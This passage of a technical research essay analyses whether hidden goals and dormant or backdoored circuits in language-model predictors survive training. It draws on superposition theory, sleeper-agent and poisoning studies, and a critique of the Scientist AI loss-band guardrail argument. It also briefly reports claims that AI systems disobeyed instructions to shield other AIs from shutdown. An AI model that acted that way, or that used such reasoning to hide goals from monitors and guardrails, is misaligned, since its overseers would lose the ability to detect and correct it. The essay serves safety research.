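These corrections are rare, but there may be many of them in total. A model that makes a trillion predictions during training would encounter a one-in-a-million situation about a million times. Training would therefore have many chances to correct a 5-nat error, even though the error barely affects the average loss. A low p thus protects a harmful circuit much less than the tiny change in loss suggests.

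The circuit is much better protected if the situation that activates it never occurs in training. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, small changes to its incoming weights do not change the output, and its outgoing weights multiply zero, so the gradient on both is exactly zero. The loss then doesn't depend on what the circuit would do if it were active. Weight decay still shrinks the circuit's weights, and useful features can still overwrite them.

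This assumes that the circuit's detector never fires by mistake. In the earlier example with a width of 1,000 and a loose threshold of 0.5, noise alone set off a detector on about 2.6% of inputs. If each false firing caused a full 5-nat distortion, the average loss would rise by 0.13 nats, and training would have ample opportunity to correct this. The distortion could be smaller if the detector's reading barely passed the threshold. Even so, the gradient leaves a circuit unchanged only if its trigger is absent and its detector is strict enough not to fire on noise.

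Corrections could also leave the circuit in place and make its detector stricter, so that it no longer fires on any training input but still fires on some inputs outside the training data. The circuit, which received a strong gradient while it was harmful, would then receive none.

### Rare gradients under Adam

Most language models are trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which handle rare gradients differently from plain gradient descent. They divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. The parameter β₂ sets how quickly the influence of older gradients on this estimate decays, over a timescale of about 1/(1 − β₂) steps.

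This makes rare gradients have a larger effect on a weight that nothing else uses. After many steps without a gradient, Adam's estimate of gradient size is close to zero. If we ignore momentum and the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, a single gradient then moves the weight by about η/√(1 − β₂), however small the gradient is. With β₂ = 0.95, that is about 4.5 times the learning rate η.

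We can use this to estimate how large a weight can stay when the data that supports it is rare. If a useful gradient arrives once every N steps, weight decay removes about Nηδw from a weight of size w between gradients. The two balance at w = 4.5/(Nδ). The learning rate cancels out, so lowering it only makes the weight approach this value more slowly. With δ = 0.1, the weight settles at about 0.045 if a gradient arrives every 1,000 steps, and at about 0.0045 if one arrives every 10,000 steps. Whether the circuit still works with weights that small depends on the rest of the network.

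Rare outputs are different because the model gives every token some probability on every input. Kar shows that adaptive optimisers tend to underestimate rare tokens. The gradient pushes a token's logit up strongly when that token is the correct answer and down slightly when it is not. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when the token's predicted probability matches its frequency. An adaptive optimiser divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size. This estimate is largest just after the token appears, which weakens the upward push, and as it fades, the downward pushes get stronger.

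For Adam without momentum and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the probability at which training settles. If κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the optimiser's memory, the token ends up with approximately

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

of its true probability. This is 77% for κ = 1, 22% for κ = 5 and 3% for κ = 10. With β₂ = 0.95 and 4,096 predictions per step, κ exceeds 10 for every token rarer than about one in 830,000. When tokens appeared at random intervals in simulations, the underestimate for large κ was even bigger than the formula predicts.

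Kar's paper is a recent preprint by a single author, and its theorem covers only the constant terms in the output layer. If the effect holds more widely, training can leave rare outputs too unlikely even when the loss rewards them. Every training step pushes down the probability of a token that never occurs in the data, but no step pushes against a circuit that would produce a common token in an unseen situation, so the effect would not imply that training suppresses all dormant behaviour.

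### When useful features protect dormant weights

Machinery that the loss does not reward can avoid adding to the weight penalty if it consists of weights that training already keeps for useful features. Sharing neurons with those features is not enough. Suppose a layer's weights are the sum of two patterns, one for a useful circuit and one for a dormant circuit. If the patterns are unrelated, the layer's sum of squared weights is about equal to the two patterns' separate sums added together, so the dormant circuit adds about as much penalty as it would in a layer of its own.

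Weight decay shrinks both the useful pattern of weights and the dormant circuit, but the gradient from the data directly restores only the useful pattern. The dormant circuit therefore survives indefinitely only if it is a by-product of weights the network needs anyway, so that restoring those weights also restores the circuit.

This could be true of much of a dormant circuit. A detector for a rare combination of features might need few weights of its own, as Hänni and colleagues showed with random layers. A model that predicts fiction also needs circuits for writing false statements. A dormant circuit could then consist mostly of existing parts, with a few new weights connecting the detector to the response. Those weights would still decay, unless they were by-products too.

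The argument so far concerns how long machinery would last if it existed, but the machinery must first arise. A circuit that takes b bits to specify has about a 2⁻ᵇ chance of appearing in random weights, which for 50 bits is less than one in a quadrillion. Many different circuits might do the same job, which raises the chance, but an elaborate circuit is still very unlikely to appear by luck, even when interference is low.

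### Overlap that the network does not need

There is evidence that training leaves some unnecessary structure in place. Lecomte et al. (2023) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can come to respond to several unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity and attribute it to random starting weights combined with causes such as regularisation (penalties on the weights) or noise in the neurons.

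In the simplest version, each feature starts with small random weights to all m neurons. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights makes the largest one grow and the rest shrink, so the feature ends up on a single neuron. Any two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU removes the interference, as it does in an antipodal pair, and both features stay on the neuron. With n features, there should be about n²/(4m) of these opposite-sign collisions. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about four, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature.

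In this version each training input contains only one feature, so features that share a neuron never interfere, and the loss does not reward separating them. If features sometimes occurred together, the gradient would push them apart, and it isn't clear how much sharing would remain. Shi and colleagues note that the results establish the mechanism in simplified settings, and they also observe it in trained models.

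The result shows that training leaves a harmless arrangement as it is. But the network stored all the features in that arrangement because they helped lower the loss, so the result is weak evidence that training would store a feature that doesn't.

### Single training examples as features

Networks do store things that are useless on new data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the toy model on a fixed set of T examples instead of an endless supply. Each example had about ten active features out of 10,000, and most of the networks they examined had only two dimensions.

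With few training examples, the network stored each example as if it were a feature, instead of storing the real features. The examples' hidden vectors formed the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, the network stored five real features as a pentagon and mostly left out the rest. Between these extremes, the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new data rose and then fell as the number of examples grew.

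A stored example is about as rare as a feature can be, since it occurs once in the training set and essentially never again. Adam Jermyn independently repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, though the real features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He also found that networks started to learn real features once each had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, across several firing probabilities. Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

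A network can store features for memorized examples alongside features that generalize. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times and so made up about 0.02% of the data. The network stored four real features and used the place of the fifth, which would have been useful on new inputs, to store the repeated example.

The training loss does reward this machinery, because memorising an example lowers the loss on that example. The machinery therefore counts as useful in the calculation above, even though it is neutral or harmful on new data. When researchers deliberately train dormant behaviour into a model, they also use data that reward it. The experiments therefore show how a finite training set can reward very rare machinery enough for a network to store it, but they leave open what happens to machinery that no example rewards.

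Training is less likely to make large language models memorise in this way when it uses most of the data only once. Pinto and colleagues note that such models typically train in a single pass, so the optimiser directly minimises the expected loss on new data. Passages that appear many times in the data would be an exception.

Later work suggests that training can also discard memorised examples. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53, a task where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The effective number of features fell sharply around epoch 60, just as the network began to generalise. The researchers interpret this as the network replacing a lookup table with a compact rule. Earlier studies cited by Pinto and colleagues found that weight decay is critical for such late generalisation, which fits the idea that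 weight decay removes machinery once the loss no longer depends on it.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues tested it on networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, trained on three tasks. The answer to each task depended on whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, with the largest drops in narrow networks.

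In an exploratory experiment, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, even though an earlier study had found that it makes neurons respond to more features. They tentatively suggest that the network has to spread each feature over several neurons to protect it, and that these copies use up capacity, so the network stops representing the least useful features.

If they are right, dropout makes capacity scarcer, and neutral machinery should be among the first things a network loses. The experiment does not test this directly. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks were losing useful features too, and the measure gives little weight to features that rarely fire. Dropout also puts no direct pressure on a circuit that is never active in training, because switching off a neuron that already outputs zero changes nothing.

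## What has been measured in trained language models?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers can't apply the toy-model formulas directly. Instead, they have measured how the loss falls as models get wider, and how much worse a narrower copy of a model performs. To study dormant behaviour, they have trained it into models and checked whether the models still work normally.

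### Loss and width

In the toy model, loss falls roughly as 1/m once the network is wide enough to represent every feature. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for the same pattern in four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A language model last multiplies its final hidden vector by a matrix called the language model head, which has one row for each token. Each row is the direction used to compute that token's score. There are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows have to overlap. Liu and colleagues scaled all rows to length one and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, but the values were too noisy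 to fit a line. None of the rows had shrunk to zero, so the models represent every token.

Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so we can learn little from the overlaps about what training does. The mean could also stay near 1/m even if a small group of rare tokens were crowded together. In the toy models that Liu and colleagues trained, less frequent features overlapped more than common ones.

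The argument that these overlaps should affect the loss assumes a hidden vector that points exactly along the correct token's row. Every other token then gets a score proportional to its overlap with that row. The model turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, and for a small score z, the exponential is about 1 + z + z²/2. The sum of the z terms depends mainly on the data, not on the width m. The z² terms are never negative, so they can't cancel. They add a loss proportional to the mean squared overlap, which is about 1/m.

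To test this, they measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^α + a constant.

The fit used the same C and α for all models, but a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The best-fit value of α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

The larger models in a family usually also have more layers, so this fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) separated them using about 200 results from the Chinchilla experiments, which trained language models of many shapes on different amounts of text. It found an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) fitted 235 of the Chinchilla results and found 0.87 ± 0.06 for width. The width exponent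 is therefore near 1, but its exact value depends on the details of the fit.

### What one dimension is worth

When Liu and Gore set the width exponent to exactly 1, the part of the loss that depends on width was 381/m nats in the Chinchilla models, where m is the width. At a width of 4,096, that is about 0.09 nats, and adding one dimension would reduce it by about 381/m², or 0.00002 nats. The corresponding fit for the Pythia models gives a reduction of 0.00003 nats, but it uses only six models, and Liu and Gore consider its evidence on width less conclusive.

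We can use this to estimate roughly how much dormant features raise the loss. If a feature takes a tenth of a dimension from useful features in a model of width 4,096, the loss should rise by about 0.000002 nats. The harmful circuit considered earlier, which caused a 5-nat error once per million predictions, added 0.000005 nats to the loss, about as much as losing a fifth of a dimension would.

These estimates are extrapolated from differences between whole models. Each extra dimension in the fit also adds weights in every layer, so the estimates are probably too high for a feature that needs a direction in only a few layers. They also treat all capacity as equally valuable, although a network could take the space from its least useful features.

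The curve doesn't show why narrow models do worse. If superposition is the reason, they represent nearly the same features as wide models but read them with more noise. Liu and Gore contrast this with an older view, in which models learn features in order of frequency and narrow models stop before reaching the rarest ones. The loss can fall as a power of the width in either case, so telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about which features narrow models contain.

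### The loss floor of narrow students

In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Below a certain size, students stop improving before they match the teacher. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that this loss floor exists because a narrow student cannot store some of the teacher's features.

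Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. To estimate how many features it has, they trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers. In the middle layer, 28,665 autoencoder features (n) were active on more than one input in 100,000, and about 218 (Ē) were active at a time. They then calculated the critical width with a formula from compressed sensing equivalent to Ē log(n/Ē), which Guo and colleagues derived for the toy model. It gives 1,065 for the middle layer, and 1,147 and 1,186 for the other two.

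The teacher is therefore slightly narrower than its estimated critical width. But the estimate depends on the autoencoder, because a larger one might split the activations into more features. The estimate also excludes features active on fewer than one input in 100,000, and these very rare features matter most here.

Sarkar and Deka then trained students of five widths, all with the teacher's 24 layers. They measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. They computed it on softened probabilities, so the values are not directly comparable with ordinary language-model losses.

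| Student width | Features predicted to be lost | Measured floor (nats per token) | Part attributed to lost features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 | 0.001 |

The researchers predicted which features each student would lose by ranking all the teacher's features by average squared activation and assuming that each student keeps as many from the top of the list as it has room for. Rare or weak features rank low, so those should be lost first. But the researchers didn't check whether any particular feature was missing from a student.

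Sarkar and Deka tested six broad concepts, including French, computer code and legal text. A simple linear classifier could detect all six from the activations of even the narrowest student, and its accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points from the accuracy on the teacher's activations. They conclude that losing thousands of fine-grained features causes the floor. The result fits that explanation, but it shows only that the broad concepts survived.

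The widest student is a problem for the explanation because its floor is 0.586 nats, even though it has the same size and shape as the teacher and could match it perfectly by having the same weights. Sarkar and Deka call this floor a baseline that does not depend on width. A more likely explanation is that the students needed more training. They saw about 490 million tokens, while the teacher saw about 300 billion. Training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its floor by another 2.8%.

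If incomplete training accounts for the whole floor at full width, it may also account for some of the differences between narrower students. The formula's fit to the five floors doesn't rule this out. The fit is close (R² = 0.993) when the predicted loss from missing features is multiplied by 8.97 and a constant is added, but a simple power law, in which the floor falls as m^(−0.47) towards 0.13 nats, fits slightly better. The two fits predict different floors for a very wide student.

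The power law is also much flatter than 1/m. This could be because the students are dropping features, since the loss in the toy model depends only weakly on width when a network is too narrow to represent every feature. Incomplete training could also explain it.

If we accept their attribution anyway, removing one of the least important features barely raises the loss. The student of width 768 is missing 7,989 features, which together account for 0.014 nats, or less than two millionths of a nat each on average. If dormant machinery displaced one of these features, the loss would rise by about that much.

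### Models trained to have dormant behaviour

Researchers can train a model to behave differently when a rare cue appears in its input. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made such models well known. In these experiments, the cue's frequency in the training data corresponds to the firing probability p, and the model's behaviour without the cue shows whether learning to respond to the cue disrupts its other functions.

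Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest study of this kind to train models from scratch. Not all of the models learned the cue-dependent behaviour, but those that did still wrote coherent text when the cue was absent. This was true at every size, even though the cue's share of the training text was about 20 times smaller for the largest models than for the smallest.

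In smaller experiments with existing models, Souly and colleagues also tested cues that resembled the real one. The models usually behaved normally, so their detectors didn't fire on most of these cues. But the experiments used too few prompts to show whether a detector fires falsely on one ordinary input in a million.

They mainly compared the same model's outputs with and without the cue. This shows that the behaviour stays dormant without the cue, but not whether storing it makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Testing that would require a second model that never learned the behaviour.

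Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) come closer to this comparison in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, while running ten experiments in the same training run, one of which added cue-dependent behaviours. They used the original OLMo-2-1B, trained without the experiments, as the baseline and describe the overall effect on the model's performance as minimal.

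The other nine experiments make it impossible to tell how much of any difference comes from the dormant behaviour. Some of them added mathematical problems or answers to benchmark questions, which could raise performance and hide a small decline elsewhere. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. According to the Chinchilla fit of Liu and Gore, training on 1.8% less text raises the loss by about 0.001 nats. If the changed tokens taught the model nothing about ordinary text, changing them would raise the loss about 200 times as much as a 5-nat error once per million predictions.

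Accuracy tests are also too coarse to detect differences this small. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a model that answers half of them correctly has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. Nobody would expect such a benchmark to distinguish a model of width 4,096 from one of width 4,095, and by the estimate above, a dormant feature might take only about a tenth of one dimension's capacity. In the distillation experiment, for example, the narrowest student's floor was more than twice the widest student's, but the accuracy of the concept classifiers hardly changed.

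These studies show that language models can hold dormant behaviour without obvious harm to their ordinary performance. In every case, though, the training data rewarded the behaviour, so the studies are not evidence that it would emerge without a reward.

### The missing matched pair

To test directly whether learning a dormant behaviour worsens a model's predictions on other text, experimenters could train two models that differ only in whether they learn the behaviour. Both would start from the same random weights and see the same text in the same order, except that a cue would be followed by the special response in one model's data and by ordinary text in the other's. The experimenters would then compare the models' losses, token by token, on a large amount of new text without the cue, and repeat the experiment with rarer and rarer cues.

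The circuit can raise the loss on text without the cue by firing falsely or by taking up capacity that useful features need. If the network has spare capacity and the detector is strict, the loss gap between the models should be close to zero at every p. If capacity is scarce, the gap should level off above zero as the cue gets rarer, because a working circuit needs about as many parameters however rarely it runs. The experimenters would have to check that the behaviour still works at each p, because a model that never learned it would also show no gap.

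The main difficulty is random variation between training runs. Two of Sarkar and Deka's narrowest students, trained with different random seeds, ended about 0.003 nats apart, which is more than 1,000 times the estimated effect on loss of a tenth of a dimension in a model of width 4,096. Matching the starting weights and the order of the data would reduce this variation, but probably not by enough, because small differences early in training can grow.

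Narrow models with many dormant behaviours would make the effect easier to see. At a width of 512, the Chinchilla fit implies that losing one dimension raises loss by about 0.0015 nats. If a model learned 100 behaviours with separate cues, and each took a tenth of a dimension, its loss on ordinary text would rise by about 0.015 nats, nearly five times the difference between the two students. Models this small take little enough compute that many pairs could be trained. Varying the number of behaviours and the frequency of their cues would show how much each behaviour adds to the loss, and whether that amount shrinks as the cues become rarer.

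## How far does the argument carry over to a hidden goal in a predictor?

Suppose a hidden goal distorts a predictor's answers on a share p of inputs, and each distortion raises the loss on that input by H nats. If the machinery for the goal causes little interference and the network has spare parameters, the goal adds about pH to the average loss. If pH is smaller than the predictor's residual loss, which is the gap between its loss and the lowest attainable loss, a low loss can't rule the goal out.

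Residual losses are large by this standard. By the earlier estimate from the Chinchilla models, finite width alone accounts for about 0.09 nats of loss per prediction at a width of 4,096. That is roughly 19,000 times the average loss from a 5-nat error once per million predictions. Judged by size alone, the 0.09 nats could include a 5-nat error on almost 2% of predictions.

For the argument to apply, the hidden goal must be active on only a small fraction of inputs, but that fraction can still include many inputs. If a predictor answers a billion queries and distorts 10,000 of the answers, the goal is active on only one query in 100,000, yet those 10,000 answers could be enough to cause serious harm.

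This argument treats a hidden goal like a rare feature. It assumes that the goal's machinery is active about as rarely as the distortions occur, that the machinery's parts interfere no more than independent features do, and that the network has enough capacity for them.

### The check that runs on every input

Even if a hidden goal rarely changes an answer, the network has to check every input for an occasion to act on it. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to be stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between queries. It therefore has to recognise each occasion afresh, unless the query includes a record of earlier ones.

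The simplest check reads a few features the network already has and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold has to be strict because of incoming interference, but the check adds no activity on ordinary inputs. A more elaborate check adds intermediate features, which may fire often. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, adding 20 intermediate features that are each active on half of all inputs would raise the mean active count from 50 to 60. By Guo and colleagues' formula, this would increase the loss from crosstalk by nearly 40%. If each were active on one input in a thousand, the increase would be less than 0.1%.

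A network could limit the added crosstalk by running the check in stages. An accurate predictor probably has a feature for whether a query is about harm, and the remaining steps could run only when that feature is active. If 1% of queries are about harm, the 20 features would add at most 0.2 to the mean number of active features, and the loss from crosstalk would rise by less than 1%. These figures are illustrations based on the toy model, and nobody seems to have measured such a check in a trained network.

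The check can be simpler when the goal is less adaptable. A fixed rule, such as underestimating the risk whenever a certain chemical comes up, needs little checking but works only in the situations it fits. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk about predictors without goals, describes dangerous agency as achieving a goal robustly, despite randomness and even opponents. To do that, a predictor would have to work out which answer serves the goal in each new situation. This takes more computation, some of which the network may have to do before it can tell whether the situation is relevant to the goal. The comparison with a rare feature therefore works best for the simplest, least adaptable goals.

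### Parts that fire together

The parts of a working mechanism are active at the same time. If 30 features each fire independently on one input in a million, any given pair fires together on one input in a trillion. If they belong to one mechanism, the pair fires together on one input in a million, so simultaneous interference is a million times more frequent. The network would therefore have to avoid storing two of them as an antipodal pair.

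Suppose the mechanism activates 30 extra features whose directions overlap no more than those of other features in a layer of width 1,000. While it runs, these features raise the typical noise in each reading from about 0.26 to 0.33. The average loss barely changes, because the mechanism runs on only one input in a million.

The extra noise is a bigger problem for the mechanism itself, because it arises exactly when the network has to use these features. Longer direction vectors or more neurons per feature would help, but they would increase the weight penalty or require more parameters. Joint firing therefore makes a goal with many new parts harder to implement reliably, even though it hardly affects the loss.

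### Reusing a model of people

A hidden goal may not need many new parts, because a predictor that accurately forecasts human behavior must already represent plans, motives and lies. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and point out that a predictor can model a malicious agent without being one. To serve as a hidden goal, such a model would need a connection that lets it change answers that should report the predictor's honest estimate.

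Imitation is one such connection in language models. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but often behaves like an agent when people use it to generate text, because the humans it imitates are agents. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio argued that models also inherit drives such as self-preservation from imitating people. As evidence, he cited cases in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this behaviour hard to explain by reinforcement learning, but natural for a system that imitates humans. This is his interpretation, and the behaviour alone can't show which stage of training caused it.

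The goal needs far fewer bits if it reuses existing features. Picking out one feature among a million takes about 20 bits, so specifying a connection between ten existing features takes about 200, ignoring connection strengths. The earlier estimate for a circuit of 1,000 arbitrary AND gates was 18,500 bits.

However, the reused parts are not rare, since features for deception would be active in novels, court reports and political news. The network would therefore have to add a strict gate on their influence over factual answers. Without one, they would distort answers to many ordinary queries, and training would correct this.

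Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such connections through how they present the training data. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, uses one syntax for claims that somebody made and another for facts, such as measurements and proofs. A web page saying that the Earth is flat enters the training data as a claim by its author. The predictor learns about human goals in order to explain what people say, and users then ask it questions in the factual syntax. To explain why somebody made a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, which trains it to use the factual syntax in areas with few verified facts.

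This separation works only if the network keeps the two kinds of query apart. If it treated some factual queries as questions about what a person would say, this one fault could change many answers in a related way. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic shift in the meaning of factual statements would be dangerous if it favoured a harmful outcome. They expect such shifts to be rare because the new meanings would tend to conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and logical consequences, and the training objective penalises these conflicts.

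### Loss bands and the share of dangerous predictors

The safety argument for the Scientist AI is that dangerous predictors are extremely rare among predictors with a similar loss. It doesn't require a low loss to rule out every hidden goal.

The argument concerns a predictor behind a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would increase the log-odds of a specified harmful event. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if the guarded system still increases the log-odds of the event by more than a set limit over its whole deployment. The standard for judging this increase is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the training data. The posterior is also the training target and the only predictor for which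 the objective is zero.

Bengio and colleagues group predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same value of the objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, when the predictors come from random initialisation. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

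For example, if R_shell is 10⁻¹² and training increases the dangerous share at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻⁹. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether R_shell and the increase from training are both small.

The case for a small R_shell applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. The predictor must underestimate the risk on each of many queries while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its loss band. The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 safety-critical turns each. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this a heuristic and says its theorem doesn't assume independence. In his talk, Bengio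 used a similar example from Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance, which requires that no part of training, including the choice of which version of the network to keep, rewards a predictor for the effects of its released answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Without a reward for them, training could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations, such as a link between dangerousness and the size of the gradients. Consequence invariance therefore removes an important route to hidden goals, but it doesn't show that the accidental correlations are weak.

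An appendix replaces the independence heuristic with a geometric argument. In the simplest case, it treats a predictor's errors as a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose this vector has a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. Those dimensions contain 1% of the squared error on average, and the probability that they contain at least 2% is below 10⁻⁶⁷⁷. This probability comes from the standard bound, because the paper's formula has two terms in the wrong order and gives an even smaller number.

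The increase from training could cancel even a geometric factor this small. According to the paper, the logarithm of that increase should be of the same order as the number of harm-relevant dimensions. In this example, an increase of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴³, would more than cancel the factor. If the harm required 10% of the squared error instead of 2%, the factor would be about 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁰⁰, and the bound would remain tiny even after that increase. The paper doesn't establish how concentrated the errors have to be to cause any actual harm.

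It also warns that dangerous predictors may be more common if harm-relevant errors lie along flat directions, in which predictors can vary widely with little effect on the loss. Rare queries create such directions. If the objective weights squared errors by how often each query occurs, an error on a query that is a million times rarer can be a thousand times larger and add the same loss.

To counter this, Bengio and colleagues require training to give at least a minimum weight to safety-relevant queries. The minimum applies to these queries as a whole, so a particular group of them may still get very little weight. Suppose safety-relevant queries make up 1% of training, the correct probability of harm is 30%, and the predictor puts it at 1%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this error adds about 0.78 nats per query. If the predictor makes it on every safety-relevant query, the average training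 loss rises by about 0.0078 nats. If it makes it on one in a thousand of them, the loss rises by only about 0.000008 nats.

A flat direction allows large errors, but it doesn't make them all have the same sign. If the 10,000 errors in the chatbot example were independent, the probability that all of them underestimated the risk would be only about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, even if each had a 50% chance of doing so.

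### Many accidents or one switch?

The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume the errors are independent. A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so one internal feature can change many answers at once. An accurate predictor probably uses some of the same features to estimate harm in many situations. A switch that weakened those features on selected queries would lower the harm estimates for all of them, so the network would need only one switch, however many queries it affected.

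In the Go example, choosing one move in 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so a list of 100 good moves takes 664 bits, and separate lists for a thousand games take 664,000. A program that plays well stays the same size however many games it plays, so it may well be longer than the list for one game, but it is shorter than the lists for enough games. Similarly, doubling the number of chatbot users doubles the bits needed to specify each error separately, but a switch that works for all users stays the same size.

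The table compares several ways to produce the 10,000 errors. As in the earlier estimate for random weights, a mechanism that takes b bits has a share of 2⁻ᵇ.

| Source of the errors | Bits | Approximate share of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent errors, each with a probability of 1% | 66,400 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| A new circuit with 1,000 arbitrary AND gates | 18,500 | 10⁻⁵⁵⁶⁹ |
| A connection between ten existing features | 200 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
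| A connection between two existing features | 40 | 10⁻¹² |

These shares are rough illustrations. Many different circuits could do the same job, which would make the true shares larger, while the bits needed to set connection strengths would make them smaller. Two or ten features may also be too few for a goal that works in varied situations. But the table shows that the answer depends far more on how the network produces the errors than on how many it produces.

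The geometric version changes in the same way. If a single internal direction drives all the harmful errors, only one dimension matters instead of 10,000. One dimension contains at least twice its average share of the squared error in about 16% of cases, compared with fewer than one in 10⁶⁷⁷ for the 10,000 dimensions. In half of those cases, the error would exaggerate the risk instead of understating it. This assumes that the network already has such a direction, and the bits in the table roughly measure how unlikely that is.

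Superposition lets a network store the switch with little increase in loss, even in a layer with no free dimensions. This may not matter much in wide models, because giving the switch a whole dimension of its own would also raise the loss very little (about 0.00002 nats at a width of 4,096).

Bengio and colleagues discuss the related objection that training might produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own aim. They reply that the harm would still require a structured pattern of errors, whatever caused it, and that such patterns are rare within any loss band. But how rare a pattern is depends on its cause. Random weights are much more likely to produce a large pattern that has one simple cause than a pattern of the same size that needs thousands of separate causes.

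The paper's formal bound allows for this by including a correction for how much more often random initialisation produces dangerous patterns than a neutral reference distribution would. If the share of dangerous patterns were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ under the reference distribution and a shared switch raised it to 10⁻⁶⁰, the correction would be a factor of 10¹⁹⁹⁴⁰. The paper doesn't estimate the correction, but it suggests that starting the network with probabilities near 50% could help, because a dangerous predictor has to give much lower probabilities of harm. This makes sense for untrained networks, but an accurate predictor must give low probabilities to many harms anyway, because most are unlikely.

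The paper's other defence is that the predictor can explain its answers. A separate component proposes hypotheses in plain language, the predictor assigns a probability to each, and the final answer depends on them. An inner optimiser would have to show up in these explanations or distort the probabilities consistently. The paper describes such distortion as high-loss behaviour, but the loss would be high only if the distortions were frequent or heavily weighted in training. Explanations still make a hidden goal harder to implement, because the switch would have to adjust several linked probabilities, which takes more bits. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could have beliefs it can't express in words, which might not show up in its explanations.

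Neither defence settles how likely a shared switch is, and no published criticism of the loss-band argument seems to address the question. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method for building it would be inadequate, but the essay appeared before the paper and is not a reply to the loss-band argument.

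### Low cost and low probability

A hidden goal can add almost nothing to the loss and still be extremely unlikely. Suppose a switch takes 200 bits and adds 0.000008 nats to a predictor with a residual loss of 0.09 nats. Unless the loss bands are extremely narrow, predictors with and without the switch will usually fall in the same band. But if only one predictor in 10⁶⁰ has the switch, almost every predictor in the band lacks it.

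Predictors with and without the switch are about equally likely to have a low loss, so observing a low loss barely changes how likely a predictor is to have the switch. The small added loss therefore gives us no reason to think that the switch is common. And if dangerous predictors are rare, that doesn't mean a hidden goal would noticeably raise the loss.

The share may vary a lot between loss bands. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network has no persistent goals, because the coordination they require is unlikely to arise by chance, and that the hard part is keeping training from adding them. An untrained network also has no model of deception to reuse, so a hidden goal would need a whole new circuit, whereas an accurate predictor may already have most of the parts. In the table, replacing the new circuit with a connection between ten existing features raises the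 share by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁹. R_shell is the largest share in any band, so the band that determines it may contain fairly accurate predictors.

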